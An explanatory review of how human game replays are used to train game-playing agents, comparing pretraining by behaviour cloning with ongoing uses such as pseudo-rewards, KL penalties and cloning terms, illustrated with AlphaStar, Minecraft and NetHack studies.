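# Human expert replays as reward signals for game-playing agents, compared with using them only for pretraining

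## What is in a game replay, and in what ways can it train an agent?

A game replay is a recording of a game played by people. Depending on the game, the file may contain every click the players made or little more than a summary of what happened. Researchers use replays to train agents, which are programs that play the game by themselves. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes two well-known cases. AlphaGo, which went on to beat the world champion at the board game Go, began with supervised learning on expert games and then improved by playing. AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, began the same way, but its designers also kept rewarding it for following human strategies as it trained. Replays can therefore be used only at the start of training or throughout it,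 and the designer's options depend first on what the file contains.

### What the file holds

A StarCraft II replay is a list of every action both players took, together with the random seed, the number from which the game generates its chance events. The file contains no pictures, but the game is almost entirely deterministic, so the engine can rebuild the match by running the same actions again. The file also records the map, the length of the match, the result, each player's actions per minute, and each player's matchmaking rating (MMR), a measure of skill (*StarCraftImage*, 2024).

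Researchers can use the rating to choose whose play the agent will see, and their choices have differed considerably. *StarCraft II* (2017), an early paper on the game as a research problem, used 800,000 games with a mean rating of 3,789. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) required only that one of the two players be above 2,500, roughly the top 60% of the ladder, so its data includes players who are experts only in a loose sense. *TacticCraft* (2025) discarded everything below 4,800.

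The file does not record what the players saw. Training a network requires pairs of situation and action, so someone has to play each replay back through the game engine and save the state at each moment. For the roughly 18,000 replays of the 2021 project, this took about two days on a 16-thread processor. Ma, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Esports World Model Dataset*, load each StarCraft II replay in the matching version of the game and run it once for each player with the "fog of war" on, which hides whatever that player's own units cannot see. An agent trained on the full map would learn to respond to armies that the human could not see and that the agent will not see either when it plays.

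Replays of other games contain different data. Ma and colleagues recover the complete match state and all ten players' orders from Dota 2 replays, and button presses and viewing angles from Counter-Strike 2 replays.

A video shows the situations in a game but not the player's actions, so some datasets infer them. Ma and colleagues mention NitroGen, which inferred the actions in 40,000 hours of public footage from more than 1,000 games by using controller displays overlaid on the picture. They also mention VPT, which trained a network on a small labelled collection to infer the player's actions, then used it to label a large amount of other video. An agent that copies such labels will learn the network's errors as if they were human actions.

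Replay files from Slay the Spire 2 have a different gap. In this single-player game, the player builds a deck of cards and uses it to fight through three acts. Players upload their run files to a community site, Spire Codex. Each file records the character, difficulty, seed and result, and the cards, relics (items with permanent effects), gold and health that the player gained or lost on every floor, but not the cards played in each fight. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) worked backwards from the final deck, undoing one floor's changes at a time. From 25,711 runs, it recovered the player's deck and resources just before 331,697 fights, but it could not recover the order of the draw pile or the counters on the relics. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (Chen and Xie, 2026) runs the game in a host program that reproduces a run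 exactly from its seed and actions, but the uploaded files omit the actions. An agent can therefore learn from these files which decks people won with, but not how they played them.

### Learning from wins and losses

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. We can introduce its vocabulary with a tiny war game. The player first chooses to save or spend money, then chooses to attack or defend. The game then ends in a win, worth +1, or a loss, worth −1. Saving and then attacking wins 80% of the time, saving and then defending wins 40%, and spending wins 50% whatever the second move is.

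The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In this example, every action starts with a probability of one half. The reward is the number the game gives the agent, here only at the end, and the return is the sum of the rewards still to come (many methods count later rewards slightly less). The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there under its current policy. After saving, the agent attacks half the time, for an average return of +0.6, and defends half the time, for an average of −0.2, so the value of having saved is +0.2. The value of having spent is 0. The agent is equally likely to save or spend at the start, so the value of the opening position is +0.1. A value function estimates these values, usually with a neural network.

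An action's advantage is the return it leads to on average, minus the value of the situation in which the agent took it. Saving has an advantage of +0.1, and attacking after saving has one of +0.4. A policy-gradient method changes the parameters of the policy in the direction

advantage × gradient of ln π(action | situation),

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the action. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less.

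The agent is not given the 80% and 40% figures and learns only from single games. When it saves and then attacks, it still loses one time in five, and the update then makes both moves less likely, even though they were the best ones. Over many games these errors average out, but in a longer game a single noisy result is used to judge more moves. Chen, Yu and colleagues count about 800 decisions in a run of Slay the Spire 2 with one of the characters, and luck with the cards can win a run after poor decisions or lose it after good ones. They therefore also give the agent small rewards for each floor and each boss, a technique called reward shaping. Another difficulty, which Chen and Xie point out, is that most losses at the highest difficulty come in late boss fights that a learner seldom reaches, so it gets the least practice in the fights it most needs to learn.

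An agent learning a game with an opponent needs something to play against for millions of games. In self-play, it plays copies or earlier versions of itself, which get stronger as it does. Self-play isn't needed in single-player games because they have no opponent.

### Copying the players

Behaviour cloning uses no reward. For every recorded situation *s* and human action *a*, training lowers −ln π(*a* | *s*), which raises the agent's probability of choosing that action. The same games can also train a value function. The networks in the 2017 StarCraft II paper had two outputs, one predicting the player's next action and the other predicting the winner.

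The weakness of cloning is that errors can compound. Suppose the cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε on each move in the kind of situation the replays contain. If ε is 1%, it gets through 800 moves without a mistake in about one game in 3,000. A single mistake can lead to a situation no expert reached, and the policy may then go wrong on every remaining move. In a game of T moves, a mistake can come on any move and spoil up to T others, so the expected number of mistakes can grow as T²ε in the worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) set out to improve on this bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

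Ross and colleagues showed the effect in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track the kart could fall off. A human drove, and a simple controller learned to steer from the recorded laps. Training on more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and contained hardly any recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the clone got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped well before reaching them, so the data had no examples of getting unstuck.

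DAgger lets the learner play, asks an expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. In a kart-racing game, the learner's kart no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of this. But DAgger needs an expert who can answer during training, and the players in a replay archive are no longer available. Reinforcement learning after cloning also lets the agent practise in the situations its own mistakes create, but it uses the task reward instead of an expert's answers.

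How often cloning goes this wrong is less settled than the T² suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss given above need not require more expert games as games get longer. This holds if the total reward stays within a fixed range, as it does with a single win or loss, and the network can represent the expert's policy. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) found that when the network cannot represent that policy, questioning the expert during play helps if the learner uses the answers to model how good each action is. The policy behind replays pooled from thousands of people with different habits is probably hard to represent, but this is uncertain because both groups' control experiments used trained networks as experts rather than people.

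### Measuring distance from human play

Several methods need a number for how far the agent's policy has moved from the human one. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, defines it for two distributions P and Q as

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(*a*) · ln( P(*a*) / Q(*a*) ),

with the sum running over all actions *a*. It is zero when the two are equal.

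On the second move of the war game, people who have saved might attack 90% of the time and defend 10%. For an agent that does each half the time, KL(agent, human) would be 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the agent shifts to attacking 80% of the time and defending 20%, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. For the evenly split agent, KL(agent, human) is 0.51 and KL(human, agent) is 0.37. The gap widens when humans almost never choose an action. If they defend only once in a thousand games, KL(agent, human) rises to 2.76, while KL(human, agent) rises only to 0.69. A penalty based on KL(agent, human) therefore strongly discourages moves that are missing from the replays, which include blunders but may also include good moves that nobody has thought of.

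### Five places in the training loop

Reinforcement learning repeats one cycle. The agent starts from some position and plays. The learner then sums the rewards into returns, gathers moves into a batch, and updates the network to lower a quantity called the loss. Replays can be used at any of these steps, or before the first cycle.

| Use of the replay | What the file must supply | Where it enters |
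|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Situations and actions | The network's weights, before the first cycle |
| Reward | Anything to compare with the agent's own game | The return |
| Auxiliary target | Situations, with actions or results | The loss, at each update |
| Permanent training data | Situations, actions and rewards | The batch, next to the agent's own moves |
| Starting position | A state that the engine can load | The first moment of a practice game |

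A designer who uses replays only for pretraining clones a policy from them, then trains it further with reinforcement learning without using the replays again. During that later training, only what the agent's weights retain from pretraining keeps it close to human play.

A reward can be based on limited data. In StarCraft II, a build order, the timed list of what a player constructed, is enough to compare two games, and *TacticCraft* notes that researchers have used build orders as reward signals. Chen, Yu and colleagues used a cruder reward term that compared the size of one agent's deck with the decks of human winners, but they removed it before training ended.

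One kind of auxiliary target is a cloning term added to the loss, which applies in the situations that the replays contain. Another is a human anchor, a frozen cloned policy that the agent is penalised for departing from. The anchor can apply wherever the agent goes, but in a situation unlike any in the replays, its output is only a guess at what a human would do.

When replays serve as permanent training data, the recorded human moves stay in the replay buffer, the store from which the learner draws its batches. (The buffer's name is unrelated to game replay files.) This suits methods such as deep Q-networks, which estimate the return of each action and can learn from moves the agent did not choose. A plain policy gradient cannot use human moves as they are, because its formula averages over the agent's own choices.

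When replays supply the starting positions, the agent doesn't have to play like a human. It starts from a position that a person reached and chooses its own moves, as Chen, Yu and colleagues had their agent do in reconstructed fights.

### Why a reward and an auxiliary target teach different things

If the experts in the war game nearly always attack after saving, one designer might give the agent a pseudo-reward of 0.5 whenever it does the same. Another might add an auxiliary term to the loss that raises the probability of attacking in that situation.

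The pseudo-reward raises the value of having saved from 0.2 to 0.45, because the evenly split agent collects the bonus half the time. The advantage of saving on the first move rises from 0.1 to 0.225, because that move gets credit for leading to the bonus on the second. The auxiliary term leaves this advantage at 0.1, because it changes only the probabilities of the second move, apart from any accidental effect through a shared network. The advantage later grows to 0.26, once the agent attacks 90% of the time after saving, because saving then wins more games.

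The difference shows when the human habit is bad. Suppose the experts defend after saving, which wins only 40% of games. A pseudo-reward of 1 for defending raises the average return of saving and defending from −0.2 to +0.8, above the +0.6 for saving and attacking. The agent will learn to save so that it can defend, and will lose most of its games. A bonus of 0.5 would have raised the return only to +0.3, too little to make defending better than attacking. Suppose instead that an auxiliary term makes the agent defend 90% of the time after saving. The value of saving drops to −0.12, while spending is worth 0, so the agent learns from the task reward to spend. It still copies the bad habit whenever it has saved, but it learns to avoid saving and wins half its games, compared with 80% under best play.

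A penalty for departing from a human anchor can go in either the reward or the loss. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out the consequences for language models, where each token (a word or piece of one) counts as an action. A separate KL loss at each step ignores how an action affects later steps, so it supplies at best part of the gradient. The full gradient weights each action by the sum of ln(π/π_anchor) from that step to the end, much as a return adds up later rewards. An agent trained with the full gradient therefore has a reason to avoid moves that lead to positions where it will stray from human play.

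Tang and Munos also warn against estimating the KL divergence from sampled actions and then differentiating the plain log ratio. The resulting gradient averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise. If a game has few legal actions, a designer can avoid this problem at each step by summing over all of them.

Auxiliary targets for the value function fall in between. Many policy-gradient methods calculate the advantage of earlier moves from the estimated value of later situations. If the value network learns from human results that players who saved tend to win, the estimated advantage of saving rises, even though the rewards stay the same.

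## What changes when replays are used throughout training and not only at the start?

Pretraining on replays changes the agent's starting policy. The agent then learns from the task reward alone, and the best policy for that reward is the same whether the agent started from human play or from random moves. If training always found the best policy, the starting point would affect only how long training took.

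A lasting reward for matching human play, or a lasting penalty for departing from it, changes what training maximises, so it can change which policy is best. In the war game, a large enough pseudo-reward made saving and then defending the best strategy, even though that strategy loses most games. A penalty that fades to zero is a compromise, because it guides the agent early in training but leaves only the task reward to determine which policy is best by the end.

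The main argument for using replays throughout is that training does not reliably find the best policy. An agent can lose what it learned from people before that knowledge has helped it win any games. It may give up a strategy it still plays badly, or forget a skill it has not yet needed.

### Giving up air units too early

Suppose human players open with air units in 20% of games and ground units in 80%, and a cloned agent does the same. The agent wins 50% of its games with ground units. With air units, it wins 20% before practice and 70% after. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the average return is 0 for ground units, −0.6 for air units before practice and +0.4 for air units after practice. The best policy is to learn to use air units and then always open with them.

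Let *p* be the probability of opening with air, and let the policy's one parameter be the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The policy gradient for two options then gives

average change in log-odds per game = step size × *p*(1 − *p*) × (return of air − return of ground).

At the start *p* is 0.2, so the opening position has a value of −0.12. The advantage is −0.48 for air and +0.12 for ground. With a step size of 0.1, the log-odds of air fall by 0.1 × 0.16 × 0.6, or about 0.01, per game. The agent then plays air slightly less often and gets less practice with it, so the return of air stays at −0.6 and the log-odds keep falling. Air would eventually win 70% of games, but this doesn't affect the update because the agent has not yet played any games at that level.

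How much this matters depends on how much practice air play requires. The table compares an agent that keeps playing air in 20% of games, by whatever means, with one that starts at 20% but doesn't stay there. The results average out the luck of single games.

| Air games needed to master air | Total games if air stays at 20% | Total games if air only starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | about 1,100 |
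| 100 | 500 | about 21,000 |
| 200 | 1,000 | about 8.4 million |

By its 200th air game, the second agent is choosing air about twice in a million games. Air now wins 70% of the time, but the agent plays it so rarely that it would need about 12.7 million more games to bring air back up to half of its openings. A better starting point only postpones the problem, since an agent that began with air in half of its games would still have needed about a million games to play air 200 times.

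### When exploration is enough

Pretraining on replays should be enough if something else keeps the agent trying air strategies for long enough. Designers often add a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy, which would keep the agent trying both options in a simple two-way choice. But a real opening is a long series of actions, and an agent acting at random will almost never produce one.

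*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case of this in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making tools. The agent used a mouse and keyboard, as people do, and had to hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive steps to get one log from a tree. An agent that pressed the button with probability one half at each step would have a one in 2⁶⁰ chance of doing this. An agent trained from random weights with an entropy bonus never learned to collect logs reliably.

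An agent may not need human data if the controls are easier. The agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) learned from scratch to find diamonds in Minecraft within 100 million steps, in a version of the game that shortened how long it had to hold a button down.

Starting from human play also helps only if the clone has picked up the option. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary cloning can fail to cover all the actions the demonstrators would take, and describes this coverage as a minimal condition for effective fine-tuning. Suppose a position occurs in only five replays, and players choose air there 20% of the time. There is a 33% chance that no player chose air there in those five replays, and a clone that fits the data exactly will then never choose it there. The paper's alternative form of pretraining keeps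 such actions possible without weakening the starting policy, and it leaves the later training objective unchanged.

### Forgetting skills before they are needed

An agent can also forget a skill without any evidence that the skill is bad, unlike the agent in the air-and-ground example, which kept losing with air. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so an update that improves play in the early game can ruin play in the late game, even if the agent has not reached the late game since training began.

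In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) built a tiny game that shows how this happens. The agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then walks left to bring it home. It observes a single number, which is −*c* on the way out and +*c* on the way back. Its policy has two parameters, a weight *w* and a bias *b*, and it steps right with probability σ(*w* × observation + *b*), where σ converts log-odds into a probability. Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained the agent only on the walk home.

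Suppose pretraining has set *b* to −3 and left *w* near zero. The agent then steps left 95% of the time, which is correct on the way home but not on the way out. To reach the apple it must learn to step right, and if *c* is small, training achieves this mostly by raising *b*. Once *b* reaches +3, the agent also steps right 95% of the time on the way home, so it has lost the skill of walking home that it learned in pretraining. If pretraining had stored that skill in *w* instead, the two walks would not have interfered with each other. In the experiments, forgetting was worse when *c* was smaller and when the apple was further away.

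Wołczyk and colleagues describe two ways this can arise in larger games. In one, the agent has learned only the later part of the task and must learn the earlier part from scratch. In the other, it has cloned an expert who could play the whole game, but small errors early on keep it from getting far. An agent cloned from human replays is usually in the second position. The replays contain plenty of late-game play, but the clone seldom survives long enough to use what it learned from them.

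### Minecraft with and without a penalty

Baker and colleagues cloned a policy from about 70,000 hours of videos of people playing Minecraft. A network trained on 1,962 hours of play by paid players had inferred the players' actions in those videos. They trained the policy further on videos of people's first minutes in a new world. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the agent for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent had 10 minutes to make the pickaxe, which usually takes skilled players more than 20.

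In one run, a penalty based on KL(human, agent) anchored the agent to human play. Divergence in this direction is large when the agent stops doing something that the clone does. The penalty's weight started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% per iteration, reaching about 0.03 after roughly 4,000 iterations of training. In another run, the weight was zero throughout.

With the penalty, the agent's reward reached 25. It made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes, respectively. Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 of about 1.4 million episodes. The agent collected only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, which are worth at most 4 points in total. The clone could already obtain all of these before reinforcement learning.

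The difference is large, but Baker and colleagues trained each version only once. They gave the version without a penalty a fair chance by trying five learning rates. At the other run's rate, it did not even learn to collect logs. A more serious problem is that the penalty had replaced the usual entropy bonus, so the run without it had nothing to encourage exploration. Baker and colleagues think the agent probably forgot skills such as making a wooden pickaxe while it was learning to chop wood. It may also have stopped trying actions that would have led it to use those skills. A direct test would give both the stalled agent and the original clone the necessary materials and compare what they did.

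The penalty also could not preserve skills the clone hardly had. When Baker and colleagues skipped the extra training on early-game videos, the agent never learned to smelt iron, even with the penalty, so it reached a reward of only about 13.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, kept a similar penalty, with a weight of 0.3, in a later Minecraft agent, Dreamer 4. They used 2,541 hours of recorded human play to train a model that predicts what the game will show next, and the agent then practised inside that model without touching the real game. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long games and found diamonds in 0.7%. It did better than the clone it started from, but this comparison measures the benefit of practice and the penalty together. They also froze most of the network during practice, which would limit forgetting even without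 the penalty.

### Measuring what the agent forgets

Wołczyk and colleagues measured forgetting more directly, but none of their demonstrations came from people. Their largest experiment used NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for every run. They started with a policy trained to imitate 115 billion moves by AutoAscend, a bot that follows hand-written rules. This policy scored about 5,200 points and rarely left the first level.

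They fine-tuned this clone with reinforcement learning, both alone and combined with three methods of preserving what it knew. Kickstarting works like a human anchor but uses the clone of the bot, and it applies in situations the agent reaches. The cloning term applies in situations from the bot's recorded games. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the network weights that mattered most to the clone. The table gives averages over 1,000 games per run.

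| Training | Score | Dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 647 | 1.02 |
| With elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| With cloning term | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| With kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Fine-tuning alone cut the agent's score to about an eighth of its starting value, slightly below that of an agent with no pretraining. Kickstarting doubled the starting score. NetHack's score is a poor measure of progress, because an agent can raise it indefinitely by killing weak monsters on the first level, as *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) points out. But the kickstarted agent also went deeper and explored more of the map. The comparison shares a weakness with the Minecraft test, because Wołczyk and colleagues turned off the entropy bonus for the methods that preserve knowledge. Here, that should have made it harder for those methods to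 explore.

To see what the agent had forgotten, the researchers let AutoAscend play until it first reached a later part of the dungeon, saved the game, and had the agent take over from there. They did this 200 times for the fourth level and 200 times for Sokoban, a branch of the dungeon where the player solves puzzles by pushing boulders. The cloning term and kickstarting both improved play on the fourth level. In Sokoban, kickstarting preserved the skill poorly, and the cloning term did better. The puzzles bring no immediate reward, and the frozen clone can't correct an agent's Sokoban play if the agent seldom gets that far, whereas the recorded games kept supplying Sokoban situations to learn from.

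A human anchor that applies only in game states the agent reaches will not protect late-game skills until the agent gets to the late game, whereas a cloning term on the replays can rehearse those skills from the first update. In a simulated robot task, Wołczyk and colleagues found that a cloning term with only 100 stored examples was enough to keep good performance, although the agent's known skills dipped more at first.

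They also ran an experiment in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a series of rooms. They pretrained an agent on the rooms from Room 7 onwards, then had it learn the whole game from Room 1. The cloning term used more than 500 games played by another trained agent. With fine-tuning alone, the agent's success in Room 7 fell steadily while it learned the earlier rooms. Its success began to recover when it reached Room 7 after about 20 million steps, but did not return to the original level. With the cloning term, success in Room 7 stayed close to that level throughout.

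The clearest evidence that it matters how late a known skill is needed comes from the robot task, in which a simulated arm had to complete several jobs in a row and had already mastered the last two. Wołczyk and colleagues varied how many new jobs came before those two. They measured how much faster the arm learned a known job than an untrained arm did, on a scale where 0 means no benefit and 1 is the maximum. For pushing an object around a wall, the benefit under fine-tuning alone was 0.18 with one new job first and zero with four. With a cloning term, it was 0.93 and 0.97. When they moved the known jobs to the beginning, the arm forgot nothing, and fine-tuning alone did as well as the other methods or slightly better.

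This suggests that using replays after pretraining matters most in long games whose later stages require different skills. The results may not carry over exactly to human data, because AutoAscend follows fixed rules and the agents that supplied the other demonstrations each had a single policy. A policy cloned from thousands of people may be less accurate, so it would take longer to reach the late game and be a less reliable guide to what the agent should preserve.

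Forgetting remains a practical problem. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (*Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained a goalkeeper for the football game EA SPORTS FC 25 and developed a way to retrain it within two to four hours when players discover a weakness. They warn that each additional round of retraining raises the risk that the goalkeeper will forget other things it has learned.

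### The case for pretraining only

An agent that uses replays only at the start is simpler to build, because the designer doesn't have to keep the replays or a frozen clone available during training, or tune a weight. That weight can be hard to set. Baker and colleagues found that a high weight kept the agent from learning to earn the reward and a low one did not protect its skills, so they made it shrink over time.

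Pretraining alone also leaves the final objective unchanged. Suppose that air units in the earlier example never win more than 20% of their games, even with practice. An agent that has to keep playing air in 20% of its games will win 44% overall, while one that is free to drop it will win 50%. The pressure that keeps an agent from abandoning good strategies too early also preserves bad ones. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can hold an agent back from improving on a weak starting policy.

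*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that a KL penalty held back a language model trained to solve mathematics problems. Although its weight was only 0.001, the penalty pulled the model back in the second stage of training until it was nearly identical to its starting point, and its results on a mathematics competition stopped improving. The developers removed the penalty from all their released models. Their model could already solve many such problems at the start, so it needed less protection than a Minecraft agent that could barely make a crafting table.

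Reinforcement learning also tends to stay near its starting point, even without a penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared it with supervised training on new tasks, using language and robot models. Both methods did about equally well on the new tasks, but reinforcement learning preserved far more of the old skills because, among the policies that solve a task, it favours those with a small KL divergence from the original. This shows only that reinforcement learning drifts less than supervised training, however, and the NetHack agent shows that the tendency to stay close can be too weak.

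Other methods protect a starting policy without changing the objective. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that robot models forget less when training changes only a small set of added weights. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) traces much of the damage to the value estimates, which are unreliable when the agent first moves from recorded data to its own experience. Its method lets the pretrained agent play for a while before updating anything. After this warm-up, the agent learned faster than agents trained with existing methods, including those that kept the old data.

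Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that continuing to use the recorded data helps in some cases and not in others. They proposed comparing the pretrained policy's average return with that of the recorded data. If the policy does better, training should stay close to the policy and can discard the data. If it does worse, training should keep using the data. They tested this rule on 63 combinations of task, dataset and pretraining method in simulated robot and maze tasks. It predicted the result in 45 and predicted the opposite in 3.

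When the pretrained policy was stronger than the data, a warm-up did better than a lasting constraint in 27 of 32 cases, and the constraint did better only when the policy was already close to the best possible. When the policy was weaker than the data, methods that kept the data did better in 19 of 23 cases. In 13 of those 23, Li and colleagues improved the results by also resetting the network to random weights, so the recorded games were more useful as training data than as a starting point.

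By this rule, a designer with human replays will often have reason to keep using them after pretraining, because clones tend to play worse than the people they copy. Baker and colleagues' first clone made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of Minecraft, while their paid players made 5.44. But Li and colleagues' methods for continuing to use the data require it to include rewards as well as actions, and Li and colleagues did not test a pseudo-reward for resembling human play.

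## How did AlphaStar reward agents for following human strategies, and how much did that add?

DeepMind's StarCraft II agent AlphaStar used human replays throughout training, and its developers measured what each use contributed. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem as the earlier air-and-ground example, in which an agent gives up air units before it has learned to use them well. The researchers therefore used replays to train the starting policy, to give the agent human strategies to follow, to reward it for following them, and to penalise it for moving away from human play in general.

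### Cloning players together with their plans

DeepMind used 971,000 replays from players rated above 3,500, the top 22% of the ladder. The researchers summarized each player's strategy in each replay as a statistic called z. One part of z is the build order, here the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed. The other part records which units, buildings, upgrades and effects were present during the game, regardless of order.

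The researchers cloned one policy for each of the game's three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg. Each policy received the game so far, together with the player's z, and learned to predict the player's next action. Two people may act differently in the same position if one is planning an air attack and the other a ground attack. Including z lets the clone learn what people do when they have a particular plan, rather than only how often they do each, and the designer can later choose the plan. The researchers set z to zero 10% of the time, so the policies also learned to play without it.

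DeepMind then fine-tuned the clones on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. In Protoss-versus-Protoss matches, this raised the win rate against the game's built-in "elite" bot from 87% to 96%. On Battle.net, the game's online matchmaking system, the three clones had an average rating of 3,699, higher than 84% of human players but far below the players in the fine-tuning games.

### Turning a plan into a reward

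During reinforcement learning, the task reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In some games, the agent received a strategy, z, sampled from human data, and pseudo-rewards for following it. In others, it received no z and could choose its own strategy.

To reward the agent for following a build order, the designer needs a measure of how far its own build order has strayed. Suppose these are the first six items in a Protoss game, where a probe is a worker and a stargate produces air units:

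- Target: probe, pylon, gateway, assimilator, core, stargate
- Played: probe, pylon, gateway, gateway, assimilator, core

The two lists differ in the last three positions, but the agent made only one real change to the plan. It built a second gateway, which pushed every later item back one place.

DeepMind used the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other. The distance here is 2, because deleting the extra gateway and adding a stargate at the end turns the played list into the target. No single change would be enough, since an insertion or deletion would leave the lists with different lengths and a replacement would correct only one of the three positions.

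A program can find the distance by comparing longer and longer parts of the lists. Let D(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* items played and the first *j* items in the target. Then

D(*i*, *j*) = min[ D(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, D(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, D(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c* ],

where *c* is 0 if the two latest items match and 1 if they don't. The three options correspond to deleting an item, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. If either list is empty, the distance is the length of the other.

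The advantage of edit distance over comparing positions grows with the length of the list. If the agent follows the rest of a 20-item plan one place late, as many as 17 positions will differ, but the edit distance will still be 2. Players often add a building in response to what they see, and comparing positions would penalize one sensible addition as if the agent had abandoned the plan.

A weakness of edit distance is that it counts every change equally. Suppose an agent follows the first five steps of the target and then builds a second gateway instead of the stargate. Its distance is only 1, although it cannot produce the planned air units. The agent in the earlier example has a distance of 2, even though its next building may well be the stargate.

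For the other part of z, DeepMind used the Hamming distance, the number of entries that differ between two lists of the same length. If the human's game included a stargate and void rays (a type of air unit) and the agent's game included neither, those two entries differ. Each entry always refers to the same thing, so the lists can be compared entry by entry. This reward also covers the middle and end of the game, which a list of 20 items may not reach.

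Each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25%, so in many games the agent could depart from the human strategy it was given, without losing reward, when that would help it win.

### Keeping the plan separate from the result

AlphaStar had a separate value function for each pseudo-reward and another for the result of the game. Each produced an advantage, and the training loss combined these advantages with different weights.

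Suppose an agent that still uses air units badly is deciding whether to build a stargate. Building it has an advantage of −0.1 for the game result and +0.3 for the build-order reward. If the result has a weight of 1 and the build-order reward has a weight of *w*, the combined advantage is 0.3*w* − 0.1, so training makes the stargate more likely if *w* is greater than one third. If the build-order reward is inactive, the advantage is −0.1, and training makes the stargate less likely.

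Separate value functions make each estimate easier to learn, because the predicted result of the game doesn't have to include a bonus that only some games have. The conflict between winning and following the plan remains, because the agent still maximises a weighted sum of the two.

The loss also included a KL penalty, which penalized the agent for diverging from the clone trained on human replays. This penalty also covered how the agent moved its units and chose its targets, which z doesn't describe. It applied throughout training, including in games where the agent had no plan to follow.

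Following human plans in training can help an agent in later games where it chooses its own plan, because the same network plays both kinds of game. For example, an agent that has practised with air units under a human plan keeps those skills when it isn't given one. Following human plans also makes the agent a more varied opponent for other copies of itself.

### What the whole system achieved

AlphaStar trained in a league, a growing collection of agents and their earlier versions. The main agents, which DeepMind later tested against people, played against themselves and past members of the league. Other agents, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Exploiters did not receive human plans, but they began as copies of the human clone, and the league periodically reset many of them to it, so replays also supplied the starting point for new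 opponents during training.

After 44 days of training, the main agents reached ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg in games where they weren't given a human strategy to follow. These ratings put AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players and at Grandmaster level, the highest league, with all three races.

The average rating was about 2,350 points higher than the clones'. That gain combines the effects of the league, the reinforcement learning and all the uses of replays, so we can't determine from it how much the pseudo-rewards contributed.

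### Adding human data one step at a time

To separate these effects, Vinyals and colleagues trained simplified versions of AlphaStar with different amounts of human data. They measured strength in Elo points, setting a bot that never acts at zero. Their model gives the probability that a player rated *r*₁ beats one rated *r*₂ as

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)/400)).

The last column of the table applies this formula to the gap between each version and the one above it.

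| Human data used | Elo | Gain | Expected win rate against previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 149 | – | – |
| Cloning only, no reinforcement learning | 936 | 787 | 88% |
| Human starting policy, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 | 84 | 55% |
| KL penalty added | 1,400 | 380 | 72% |
| z added | 1,540 | 140 | 59% |

The version that used replays only for pretraining reached 1,020, just 84 points more than the clone had before reinforcement learning. Adding the KL penalty raised the improvement over the clone to 464 points, and adding z as well raised it to 604. Continuing to use human data after pretraining therefore added 520 points, nearly three quarters of which came when the penalty was added. By the formula, the full version would beat the pretraining-only version in 79% of games.

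Pretraining made a larger difference. The version without human data barely learned to play, scoring 871 points below the pretraining-only version and well below the game's "very easy" bot, which scored 418.

The win rates in the table are probably too low. Vinyals and colleagues also give a normal approximation to their formula, which turns the 140-point gain from z into a win rate of 64%, compared with 59% from the formula itself.

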